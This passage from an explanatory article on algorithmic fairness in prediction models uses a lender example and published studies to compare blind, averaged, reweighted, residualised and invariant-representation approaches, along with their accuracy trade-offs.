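If the averaged model uses the population shares, the two conditions under which the blind model has no omitted-variable bias also determine which of the four models are identical.

| Condition | Models that make the same predictions |
|---|---|
| A adds nothing once X is known | Full, blind and averaged |
| X is unrelated to A | Blind, averaged and the best model that satisfies parity |
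| Both | All four |

In the second case, the parity model does not have to be constant, because any score that depends only on X has the same distribution in both groups.

Both methods can create a gap between groups' average scores even when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose the lender's default rate were 0.2 + 0.2X − 0.12A. Members of group 1 would default less often than their neighbours in group 0, but more of them live in the district, so both groups would default at a rate of 24%. The full model would give the groups equal average scores, but the blind model would score group 1 higher by 7.7 points on average and the averaged model by 12.

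None of the models without access to A can properly handle a feature whose meaning depends on the group. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of waist-to-hip ratio, which the European guidelines accept as a predictor of health. Typical ratios differ between the sexes, so an insurer needs to know a customer's sex to interpret their ratio correctly.

Models that produce different scores can still lead to the same decisions. The blind and averaged models both rank the district's residents as riskier, so a lender that refuses the riskiest half of applicants refuses the same people under either model. But with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the lender refuses 80% of group 1 and nobody in group 0 under the full model, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 under the blind model, and nobody under the averaged model.

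A cut-off can also enlarge a small gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that uses only sex scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. A cut-off of 0.5 then selects all the men and none of the women, which turns a gap of two percentage points into one of 100. The gaps in the lender's table are therefore an unreliable guide to the gaps in refusals.

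### Real risk or label bias

The first table measures errors as if the recorded defaults were accurate. If only a share s of the 0.3 reflects real defaults and the rest is label bias, the true rate is 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3sA. The table below gives each model's mean squared error against the true rates.

| Model | All of it real (s = 1) | Half of it real | None of it real (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.0113 | 0.0450 |
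| Blind | 0.0144 | 0.0113 | 0.0306 |
| Averaged | 0.0225 | 0.0113 | 0.0225 |
| Constant | 0.0505 | 0.0303 | 0.0325 |

The full, blind and averaged models are equally accurate when half of the 0.3 is real. When more than half is real, the full model is the most accurate, followed by the blind model and then the averaged model. The order reverses when less than half is real.

To see why, note that each of these three models predicts 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3w, where w is the weight it puts on group 1. In the full model w is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everybody else. In the blind model it is 0.8 in the district and 0.2 elsewhere, and in the averaged model it is always 0.5. The mean squared error works out as

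0.3² × [(1 − 2s)K + s²/2],

where K is the average of w², which is 0.5 for the full model, 0.34 for the blind one and 0.25 for the averaged one. If s is below one half, 1 − 2s is positive and a small K is an advantage. If s is above one half, the order reverses. The switch comes at one half whatever the sizes of the groups and however well the district predicts race, as long as the two do not interact.

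If the lender may not use race to score applicants, it still has to choose between the blind and averaged models, and the same threshold applies. The lender cannot determine s from its own records, but it only needs to judge whether most of the recorded difference is real. An audit of how its staff classify late payers might be enough for that.

### Which paths are acceptable

Even if all of the 0.3 is real, the lender has to decide which influences of race its scores may reflect. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) ties this decision to business necessity, the idea in discrimination law that a firm may use a feature relevant to its business even if the feature disadvantages a group. Like path-specific fairness, the paper's rule allows the attribute no effect on the score along an unacceptable path. Unlike path-specific fairness, it also requires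 the attribute's effect on the score to equal its effect on the outcome along an acceptable path.

| | Direct effect of race | Effect through the district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded default | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Full model | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Blind model | 0 | 0.228 |
| Averaged model | 0 | 0.12 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |

If both paths are acceptable, the full model passes. If only the path through the district is acceptable, the averaged model passes. If neither path is acceptable, the constant passes. The blind model fails in every case, because the effect through the district is nearly twice as large in its scores as in the records. This rule can distinguish the blind model from the averaged one, while definitions that only prohibit paths cannot.

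Plečko and Bareinboim regard the two criteria as ends of a spectrum because accepting no paths leads to demographic parity and accepting all of them leads to predictive parity. The criteria are still incompatible, but the question becomes which paths to accept. This is easier to argue about because the paths correspond to things such as housing or criminal records.

They apply the rule to the COMPAS data, comparing non-white with white defendants. In the recorded reoffending, about 5.1 percentage points of the gap come through criminal record and current charge and 3.2 through age and sex, while the direct effect is close to zero. In Northpointe's predictions, these figures are 7.7 and 3.8 points, and the direct effect is 6.0. In their scenario, a court accepts only differences due to age and sex, so COMPAS fails on both the direct path and the path through criminal record and current charge.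 A model that they adjusted to remove those two effects passes.

COMPAS does not ask for a defendant's race, so the 6-point direct effect presumably comes through questionnaire answers that the dataset leaves out. If a court considered some of those answers relevant, part of the 6 points might also be acceptable. The benchmark is also a record of rearrests, and the test does not detect any label bias that runs through an accepted path.

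### What closing each path costs

In a later paper, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to ignore a path. They train a model for every combination of ignored paths and record how much the error rises with each additional path ignored. The rise depends on the order in which the paths are added, so they average over all possible orders.

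In the lender's case, the error added by closing each path depends on which is closed first. Closing the direct path first gives the averaged model and adds 0.0225 to the error, and closing the path through the district then adds another 0.0280. If the lender closes the district's path first, it scores everybody in group 1 at 0.5 and everybody in group 0 at 0.2. That adds only 0.0100, but closing the direct path then adds 0.0405. Averaged over the two orders, closing the direct path adds 0.0315 and narrows the gap by 30 points, while closing the district's path adds 0.0190 and narrows it by 12, so closing the direct path narrows the gap more per unit of added error.

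On real data, the accuracy losses are distributed differently across the paths. For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Closing the path through criminal record lowers AUROC by about 12% and narrows the racial gap by 5%. Closing the path through age and sex lowers AUROC by 6% and narrows the gap by 3%. Closing the direct path barely lowers AUROC. In a credit dataset with sex as the attribute, closing the indirect path, which includes education, employment and financial history, lowers AUROC by 5% and narrows the gap by 1.5%. Closing either of the other two paths has little effect on either measure. In census data on salaries, closing the indirect path again lowers accuracy the most, but closing the direct path narrows the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost.

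Closing the indirect path substantially reduces accuracy because a criminal record distinguishes between defendants of the same race as well as between races. A model could keep much of that information by lowering the scores of the group with longer records, but under this definition the correction would count as a direct effect of race. With the direct path closed too, the model loses much of the record's information about individuals.

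A small loss of accuracy from closing a path does not show that the path is unfair. In the 2024 paper's COMPAS scenario, a team proposes closing the direct path and the path through age and sex, but keeping the path through criminal record. In the 2023 paper's scenario, a court accepts the path through age and sex but rejects the one through criminal record. Both scenarios use the same data, and nothing in the data favours either choice.

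Researchers disagree about whether fairness has to reduce accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim find that, from a causal point of view, the two almost always conflict. They note that studies which find no trade-off often use equalized odds, which a perfect prediction satisfies, or calibration, which the most accurate score satisfies. But they calculate the loss in accuracy by assuming that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the whole 0.3 is label bias, closing the direct path makes the lender's scores more accurate.

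## Balancing the training data or subtracting the attribute from the features

A modeller can also deal with the attribute by changing the data before training. Joint balancing reweights the cases so that the outcome and the attribute are unrelated in the training data. Residualising subtracts from each feature the part that the attribute predicts. Either way, the modeller can then train an ordinary model on the result.

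### Reweighting the lender's records

Joint balancing gives every case with outcome y and attribute a the weight

w(y, a) = P(y)P(a)/P(y, a).

The numerator is the share of cases that would have that combination if outcome and attribute were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have it.

| Applicants | Share in the records | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, defaulted | 28% | 17.5% | 0.63 |
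| Group 1, repaid | 22% | 32.5% | 1.48 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 7% | 17.5% | 2.50 |
| Group 0, repaid | 43% | 32.5% | 0.76 |

The lender can multiply each case's error by its weight during training, or draw a new sample in which the combinations have the right shares. Subsampling produces such a sample by discarding cases from the combinations that are too common.

Both groups now default 35% of the time. A model trained on the reweighted records with only the district as an input predicts a default probability of 0.44 in the district and 0.26 elsewhere. The district's weight is 0.18, close to its within-group effect of 0.20 and far below its weight of 0.38 in the blind model.

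It falls short of 0.20 because balancing removes the whole 42-point gap between the groups, including the 12 points that come from where people live. A larger share of group 1 lives in the riskier district, so the groups can have equal default rates only if group 1 looks safer than group 0 residents of the same district. In the reweighted data, the riskier district's default rate is 39% for group 1 and 59% for group 0. In the original records, the rates were 60% and 30%, so if that difference is real, balancing has reversed it.

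Balancing the outcome alone can make the groups less balanced. Suppose a quarter of applicants default, and group 1 contains all the defaulters and a third of the others. Group 1 is then half of the data. If the lender reweights so that half of the cases are defaults, group 1 becomes two thirds of the data.

### Four causal graphs

Whether balancing works depends on how the data arose. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) compares four causal graphs. In each, a hidden common cause links the outcome Y to an attribute A, and the modeller wants predictions that do not rely on this link. Three of the graphs describe anti-causal tasks, in which the model predicts Y from its effects, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from an X-ray. The fourth describes a causal task, in which the model predicts Y from its causes.

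| Graph | How the features arise |
|---|---|
| Simple anti-causal | Y affects some features and A affects others |
| Causal | Some features affect Y, and A affects others |
| Second confounder | As in the simple case, but another variable, associated with both Y and A, also affects the features |
| Entangled | Y affects some features, and Y and A jointly affect another |

For the anti-causal tasks, the researchers altered images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The model predicted whether each digit was less than 5. The attribute was the colour of a patch of noise across the top of the image, which was red for 95% of the images with one label and 10% of those with the other. For the causal task, a language model predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The attribute was a meaningless ending, "xxxx" or "yyyy", added to common words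 such as "the" and "my".

Each model was tested on data like its training data and on data in which attribute and outcome were unrelated. For the second test, the last two columns below give the model's accuracy in the group where it was least accurate and a measure of how far it was from equalized odds, where 0 is ideal.

| Task and training data | Accuracy, data like the training data | Accuracy, no association | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
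|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-causal, original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.539 |
| Simple anti-causal, balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.018 |
| Causal, only outcomes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
| Causal, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 |
| Second confounder, balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.094 |
| Entangled, balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.554 |

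Balancing worked as intended in the simple anti-causal task. It raised worst-group accuracy from 0.38 to 0.84. Before balancing, a second classifier could recover the colour from the network's internal representation 99.6% of the time, but afterwards it no longer could.

In the causal task, accuracy on data like the training data fell from 0.658 to 0.574. This drop overstates how much useful accuracy was lost, because some of the original accuracy came from the word endings, which predict nothing once the association disappears. On reviews without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the other model (0.583 versus 0.558).

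To add a second confounder, the researchers put a green cross on the left or right of each image and made its position correlate with the label. They balanced the training data by colour and label but ignored the cross. The network learned to use the cross, and its accuracy dropped from 0.769 to 0.647 when the cross no longer predicted the label.

In the entangled task, the patch was one colour if either the label or the attribute (A) was 1 and another colour if both were 0. Balancing cannot make the patch uninformative. If the label and attribute are independent and each is 1 half of the time, the label is 1 in two-thirds of cases with the first colour and in none with the second. A model that uses only the patch therefore gives an average score of 2/3 to cases with A = 1 and 1/3 to cases with A = 0, although both groups have the same base rate.

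These tasks are artificial, with associations much stronger than most modellers will meet. Schrouff and colleagues also tested balancing on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect blond hair. About half of the people not labelled male were blond, compared with 7% of those labelled male. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67 and cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.24 to 0.13. Starting from a network already trained on other images raised worst-group accuracy further, to 0.73, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.87. The researchers suspect another confounder, perhaps several weak ones, but did not identify any.

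### Why reweighting does not delete an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing the training data does not always remove the unwanted link from the causal graph while leaving the rest unchanged.

The weights depend only on outcome and attribute, so balancing preserves P(X | Y, A), the distribution of the features among people with the same outcome and attribute. In the simple anti-causal graph, the features are generated from this distribution, so the balanced data look as if there were no hidden common cause. In a causal task, the features cause the outcome, so selecting cases by their outcome disturbs relationships that the modeller wanted to keep.

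In a variant of the lender's population, the default rate is still 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3A, but half of each group lives in the district, so district and race are unrelated. Joint balancing makes them related, with 47% of group 1 and 55% of group 0 now in the district, because default is a collider, a common effect of district and race. Few members of group 0 default, so balancing counts its defaulters more heavily, and three quarters of them live in the district. A blind model gives the district its correct weight of 0.20 when trained on the original records, but 0.23 when trained on the balanced ones.

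After balancing the data, adding a penalty to make predictions independent of race would remove an association that the balancing created, along with useful information about default. On the Amazon reviews, models trained with such a penalty were more accurate with the original data than with the balanced data.

### Text that reveals gender or place

Balancing by subsampling also throws data away. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta compared it with a version of the attribute-averaged prediction, which can use every case. They were concerned with accuracy when a model is applied to a new population. Their 2018 paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, gives the example of a classifier that identifies smokers from their tweets. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, the classifier will treat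 words that women use as signs of smoking. It will then do badly in a population where only 10% of women smoke.

In the main experiment, the classifier predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The researchers had 6,000 users, evenly divided by city and gender, and drew samples in which the share of men who lived in New York ranged from 10% to 90%. They trained the classifier on samples with one share and tested it on samples with another.

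A classifier trained on gender and thousands of words can still attribute part of gender's effect to the words, because training penalises large weights and spreading an effect over many words keeps each weight small. The researchers therefore multiplied the gender input by 10, so that a weight one tenth as large has the same effect and the penalty no longer discourages attributing the effect to gender itself. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, this moved the weights of the most gendered words close to zero and only slightly reduced the weights of words about the two cities.

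When the association between gender and city differed greatly between training and test data, this strengthened method and subsampling were both about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. Without the multiplication by 10, averaging was about 15 points less accurate than either. When the association stayed the same, the strengthened method lost at most about 2 points of accuracy. Predicting gender with city as the confounder gave similar results.

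Subsampling did worse when some combinations of label and confounder were rare. In one task, the goal was to predict whether film reviews were positive, with horror as the confounding genre. Only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films, so subsampling discarded most of the data, and its accuracy was about ten points below that of the other methods.

In a third task, which had a real shift, the classifier used speeches to predict whether Canadian politicians were Liberal or Conservative. The confounder was whether their party was in government. The Liberals governed during the earlier parliament, used for training, and the Conservatives during the later one, used for testing. With five examples from the later parliament added to the training data, subsampling was 5 to 15 points ahead of the other methods. Averaging had overtaken it by the time 58 had been added, and finished about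 one point ahead. When the old association has reversed completely, discarding most of the old data can be better than adjusting it, at least until more new data arrive.

Landeiro and Culotta (2018) extend the method to several confounders and report that controlling for some of them reduced accuracy. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) covers the case where the training data do not record the confounder and a separate classifier has to predict it. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same adjustment to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder.

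None of this work aims at demographic parity. Landeiro and Culotta expect some outcomes, such as health, to differ between demographic groups. They object only to a classifier that relies on a difference that may not hold elsewhere.

### Subtracting what the attribute predicts

To residualise a feature, the modeller fits a regression of the feature on the attribute and keeps only the part that the regression does not explain. In the lender's population, the regression predicts X = 0.2 + 0.6A, which is the share of each group that lives in the district. The new feature is

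X − 0.2 − 0.6A.

The adjusted feature equals 0.2 for members of group 1 in the district and −0.8 for those elsewhere. For group 0, the values are 0.8 and −0.2. The adjusted feature averages zero in both groups.

A linear model gives the new feature a weight of 0.20, the same as the district's weight in the full model. Its scores average 0.35 in both groups, so residualising removes the 12-point gap that remains in the averaged model. It does this by scoring a member of group 1 in the district at 0.39 and a next-door neighbour from group 0 at 0.51. If the recorded default rates are accurate, every applicant's score is off by 21 points. The lender also needs to know each new applicant's race.

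Residualising can remove too much when the outcome differs between groups. Suppose age and disease severity, both in standardised units, have a correlation of 0.5, and a symptom score rises by 1 for each unit of either. Regressing symptoms on age alone gives a slope of 1.5, because older patients are also sicker. Subtracting 1.5 per unit of age therefore removes some of the symptoms that the disease caused.

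Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, avoids this by regressing each feature on both the confounder and the outcome, then subtracting only the confounder's part. In the example, this subtracts 1 per unit of age. After this correction, older patients still have more symptoms on average, but only to the extent that they are sicker. The modeller needs the outcomes in the training data to estimate the slope, but needs only a new patient's age to correct their symptoms. The method assumes an anti-causal task, and its basic form is linear.

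The correction for new patients matters because some modellers adjust only the training data. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, show that this is not enough. For a linear model with weight β and variables that average zero, the expected squared error on new patients is

Var(Y) + β²Var(X) − 2β Cov(X, Y).

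If X still contains the effect of age, both Var(X) and Cov(X, Y) depend on the association between age and disease among the new patients, even if the training data were balanced.

Suppose the remaining random variation in symptoms in the example has a variance of 1, as severity and age do. Training a model on corrected symptoms gives β = 0.5. If the new patients' symptoms are also corrected, the model's error is always 0.5. Without that correction, the error is 0.75 − 0.5r, where r is the correlation between age and severity among the new patients. This is 0.5 at r = 0.5 and 0.35 at r = 0.8, but 1 at r = −0.5, which is no better than predicting average severity for everyone. Correcting the new patients' symptoms therefore makes the error stable but not always smaller.

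Chaibub Neto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in real data, where they used readings from the motion sensors in people's devices to identify those with Parkinson's disease. They reversed the association between age and disease in one of the test sets. Performance dropped considerably less with corrected test features than with matching, reweighting or any other method that adjusted only the training data.

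Balancing the training data was enough in the digits experiment because the coloured patch occupied its own part of the image, where the network could learn to ignore it. A symptom score, however, combines the effects of age and disease in a single number, and no model can separate them without the patient's age as an input.

### When subtraction reveals the attribute

Residualising can also reveal the attribute it was meant to remove. The lender's original feature has two values, and each occurs in both groups. The residualised feature has four values, one for each combination of group and district, so the value reveals the applicant's race. A linear model cannot use this information, because its predictions must follow a straight line in the feature. A decision tree can make a separate prediction for each range of values, so it recovers the full model exactly.

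| Applicants | Averaged model | Balanced data | Residualised, linear model | Residualised, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Group 0, in the district | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on real data in *Confound-leakage*. They first used the outcome itself as the confounder, an extreme case in which residualising should have removed nearly all useful information. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when predicting which bank customers would open a term deposit. Residualising the features raised the AUROC to 0.98, although the new features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

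To rule out the possibility that subtraction had removed noise hiding a real signal, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers before residualising, which destroyed any real relation to the outcome. The AUROC was still 0.98, so the information could only have come from the subtraction. Across ten standard datasets, residualising improved decision trees in eight, random forests and neural networks in seven, and another flexible method in five. With weaker simulated confounders, the researchers saw signs of leakage in five of the ten.

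Leakage occurs because subtracting each group's average from a feature makes the groups' averages equal but leaves other differences between their distributions. Features with few possible values, such as yes-or-no answers and age in whole years, are especially vulnerable. Skewed features can leak too, and the risk grows with the number of features.

In the paper's medical example, a random forest used 6,016 speech measurements to predict which of 126 people had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The AUROC was 0.71 with the original features and 0.86 after the researchers residualised them for age, sex, education and depression. Residualising for depression alone gave 0.91, and residualising shuffled features for depression still gave 0.84. A clinic that trusted the improved model might diagnose depressed people with ADHD.

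Hamdan and colleagues advise modellers to suspect leakage whenever accuracy rises after residualising, and to repeat the analysis with shuffled features. They know of no test that can definitively rule leakage out.

A more thorough adjustment would make the whole distribution of the features the same in every group. Johndrow and Lum (2017) do this in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* by ranking people within their own group and giving each person the value at the same rank in the whole population. A defendant with more prior arrests than 90% of his racial group gets the number that exceeds 90% of all defendants' records. The method breaks ties at random. In the lender's case, it would record 62.5% of group 1's district residents as living there and the rest as living elsewhere. It would also record 37.5% of group 0's members outside the district as living in it, so that both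 groups have half of their members in each place. A decision tree could no longer recover race, but two applicants of the same race and address might get different scores by chance.

Adjusting each feature separately is not enough, because combinations of features may still reveal the group. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the features one after another. For each feature, they rank a person among people of the same race who have similar values of the features already adjusted. On the arrest records from Broward County, predictions from the adjusted data had nearly the same distribution for every race, and accuracy fell only slightly.

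This erases any real differences between the groups along with the false ones. Johndrow and Lum accept this because they think rearrest is a racially biased measure of reoffending. They argue that, without good evidence on how reoffending differs by race, the most reasonable assumption is that it does not. Their method loses little accuracy, but that cannot show whether the assumption is right, because they measured accuracy against the same rearrest records.

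## Representations trained to hide the attribute

Johndrow and Lum hide race by rewriting the features one at a time, which is impractical for an X-ray or a page of text. With a neural network, we can instead try to remove information about race from the internal representation, Z, a list of numbers that the network computes from its input before making a prediction. The prediction depends on the input only through Z, so if Z has the same distribution in every group, the prediction does too. The same is true of predictions from models that other people later build on Z, so a hospital could share representations of its X-rays instead of the images.

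### How a network learns to hide an attribute

A common method trains two parts of a network, an encoder and an adversary, against each other. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses an encoder that turns an input into a representation Z, a classifier that predicts the outcome from Z, and an adversary that predicts the protected attribute from Z.

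1. The encoder converts a batch of inputs into representations.
2. The classifier predicts Y and the adversary predicts A. Each has a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are.
3. The classifier and the adversary adjust their weights to reduce their own losses.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the classifier's loss and increase the adversary's.

The encoder therefore minimises

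loss on Y − λ × loss on A,

where λ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to predicting the outcome. In practice, the modeller puts a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −λ on the way back, so one pass can update all three parts.

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a penalty in the training loss for any difference between the groups' distributions of Z. One such penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the groups' averages of f(Z) over a family of functions f. If the family is rich enough, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

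Normalising flows are invertible networks, so the modeller can calculate the probability density of their outputs from that of their inputs. Fair normalising flows give each group its own network and train the networks to produce similar output densities. The modeller can then calculate a limit on how accurately any adversary could guess the group from the outputs. For accuracy averaged over the two groups, this limit is (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between the groups' output densities, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The limit is only as reliable as the estimated input densities.

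### What each kind of invariance guarantees

Marginal invariance means that Z has the same distribution in every group:

P(Z | A = 0) = P(Z | A = 1).

Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome:

P(Z | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Z | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The modeller can train for class-conditional invariance by giving the adversary the true outcome along with Z. Z then improves the adversary's prediction of A only if it contains information about A beyond what the outcome provides.

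Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, show that each kind of invariance implies a group fairness criterion. Suppose the score R is a function of Z alone. Then R falls in any given range exactly when Z falls in the set of representations that produce scores in that range, so the two events have the same probability given A. Under marginal invariance, this probability is the same in both groups, which is demographic parity. The same argument among people with the same outcome shows that class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds.

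The converse is false. A constant score satisfies both criteria even if the network's representation reveals everybody's group.

When base rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds, and the two kinds of invariance also conflict with each other. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a representation with both kinds contains no information about the outcome. A representation that has class-conditional invariance and is useful for predicting the outcome must therefore contain some information about the group. So a classifier's ability to recover sex or race from a network is not enough to show that the network is unfair, as Parikh and colleagues stress.

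### The minimum error under demographic parity

Demographic parity also sets a floor on the number of wrong predictions. Suppose that a model makes yes-or-no predictions. In group a, let bₐ be the base rate, eₐ the share of wrong predictions and rₐ the share of people for whom the model predicts the outcome. Each wrong prediction moves the number of predicted cases away from the number of actual cases by at most one, so |rₐ − bₐ| ≤ eₐ. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same predicted share, r, and

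e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − r| + |r − b₀| ≥ |b₁ − b₀|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit on the accuracy of any model built on a representation that fully hides the attribute. For at least one of the two groups, the model's error rate must be at least half the difference between the groups' base rates.

Under demographic parity, the lender's error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.42, so at least one must be 0.21 or higher. This holds even if the lender could foresee every default, in which case it would make no errors without the parity requirement. To meet the requirement, it could refuse 14% of each group, but it would then approve three quarters of group 1's defaulters. It could instead refuse 56% of each group, but the people refused would then include 42% of group 0, all of whom would have repaid. Refusing 35% of each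 group would give both an error rate of 0.21.

The bound matters less with the features the lender actually has, because most errors are due to chance. If the lender uses the full model and predicts default when the risk is above 0.5, the error rates are 0.40 in group 1 and 0.14 in group 0. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity predicts that nobody will default, which raises group 1's error rate to 0.56 and leaves group 0's at 0.14. The sum of the two error rates rises from 0.54 to 0.70, and both sums are well above the bound.

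The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 made up only 5% of applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could satisfy parity with an overall error rate of 2.1% by making all its errors in group 1. The bound also applies to errors measured against the recorded outcomes. If the 0.3 is label bias, the true base rates differ by only 0.12, and the bound on true errors falls to 0.12.

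Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding group membership can help bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rules for the groups are similar.

### Results on seven datasets

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs (edema) and detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). The protected attribute was sex, race or a community's racial composition. For the main results, they widened the difference in base rates by removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the X-ray data, they removed half of the women who had the condition.

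The researchers found that most well-known methods failed to remove the attribute accurately. The table gives their results for normalising flows. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order.

| Dataset | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
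| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
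| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

On the Dutch census, marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Removing cases does not explain the larger equalized-odds gap, which was still 0.27 under marginal invariance on the unaltered Dutch data. Marginal invariance also made calibration more unequal. The gap between average predicted risk and the actual outcome rate differed across groups by 0.22 under ordinary training and by 0.44 under marginal invariance.

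The equalized-odds gap rose on four datasets but fell on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. One likely reason is that an ordinary model tends to give higher scores to the group with the higher base rate, even among people with the same outcome. Lowering that group's scores first shrinks the gap and then reverses it, so the result depends on how far the scores are lowered.

The X-ray networks also lost information about sex among patients with the same diagnosis. Before the change, a separate classifier could predict sex within a diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.98. Afterwards, its AUROC fell to 0.63 for edema and 0.65 for cardiomegaly. On the Dutch data, marginal invariance barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.79 compared with 0.77 without it.

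Class-conditional invariance lowered the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group was very small. It never reduced AUROC by more than 0.03. Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal invariance. That conclusion holds if the recorded outcomes are accurate. If they contain label bias, class-conditional invariance equalises the groups among people who share a recorded label, even when that label is wrong, and a modeller may prefer a method that ignores the labels.

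### Treating similar people differently

Hiding people's group can require a model to treat them differently because of their group, as the lender's repaired records from the previous section show. Johndrow and Lum's method makes the recorded address independent of race, which satisfies marginal invariance. A model trained on the repaired records gives a score of 0.39 to people recorded in the district and 0.31 to the rest, matching their default rates.

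| Applicants | Chance of being recorded in the district | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 0% | 0.31 |
| Group 0, in the district | 100% | 0.39 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 37.5% | 0.34 |

To hide race from the model, the lender used race to alter the records. Both groups have an average score of 0.35, but at the same address, a member of group 0 scores three points higher on average than a member of group 1.

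An encoder that does not receive A can do something similar if the other features reveal A. Lipton and colleagues (2018) give the example of an employer whose model receives hair length but not sex. The model can select more women by favouring long hair, which helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women. The insurer's price of 0.99X₁ − 0.11X₂ works the same way, since X₂ affects it only because X₂ correlates with the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that training networks for demographic parity often made race or sex easier to recover from their internal representations, and that the more strongly parity was enforced in the predictions, the more accurate the recovery became.

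Class-conditional invariance can cause a related problem. Suppose sick patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease than sick patients in the other. The network can give both groups of sick patients the same distribution of representations only by representing a severe case in the first group the same way as a milder case in the second. A doctor could then not judge severity from the representation without knowing the patient's group.

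### What an attacker can still recover

Adversarial training often hides the attribute only from the adversary used in training. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an existing dataset, whose creators predicted race from the author's location and the words in the tweet. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to 49.0%, about what guessing would give (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its representations. The new classifier identified race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not seen.

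Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some but not all of the information. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on hiding the attribute and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all the information. The encoder probably learns to defeat its current adversary, whereas an attacker can train against the finished encoder.

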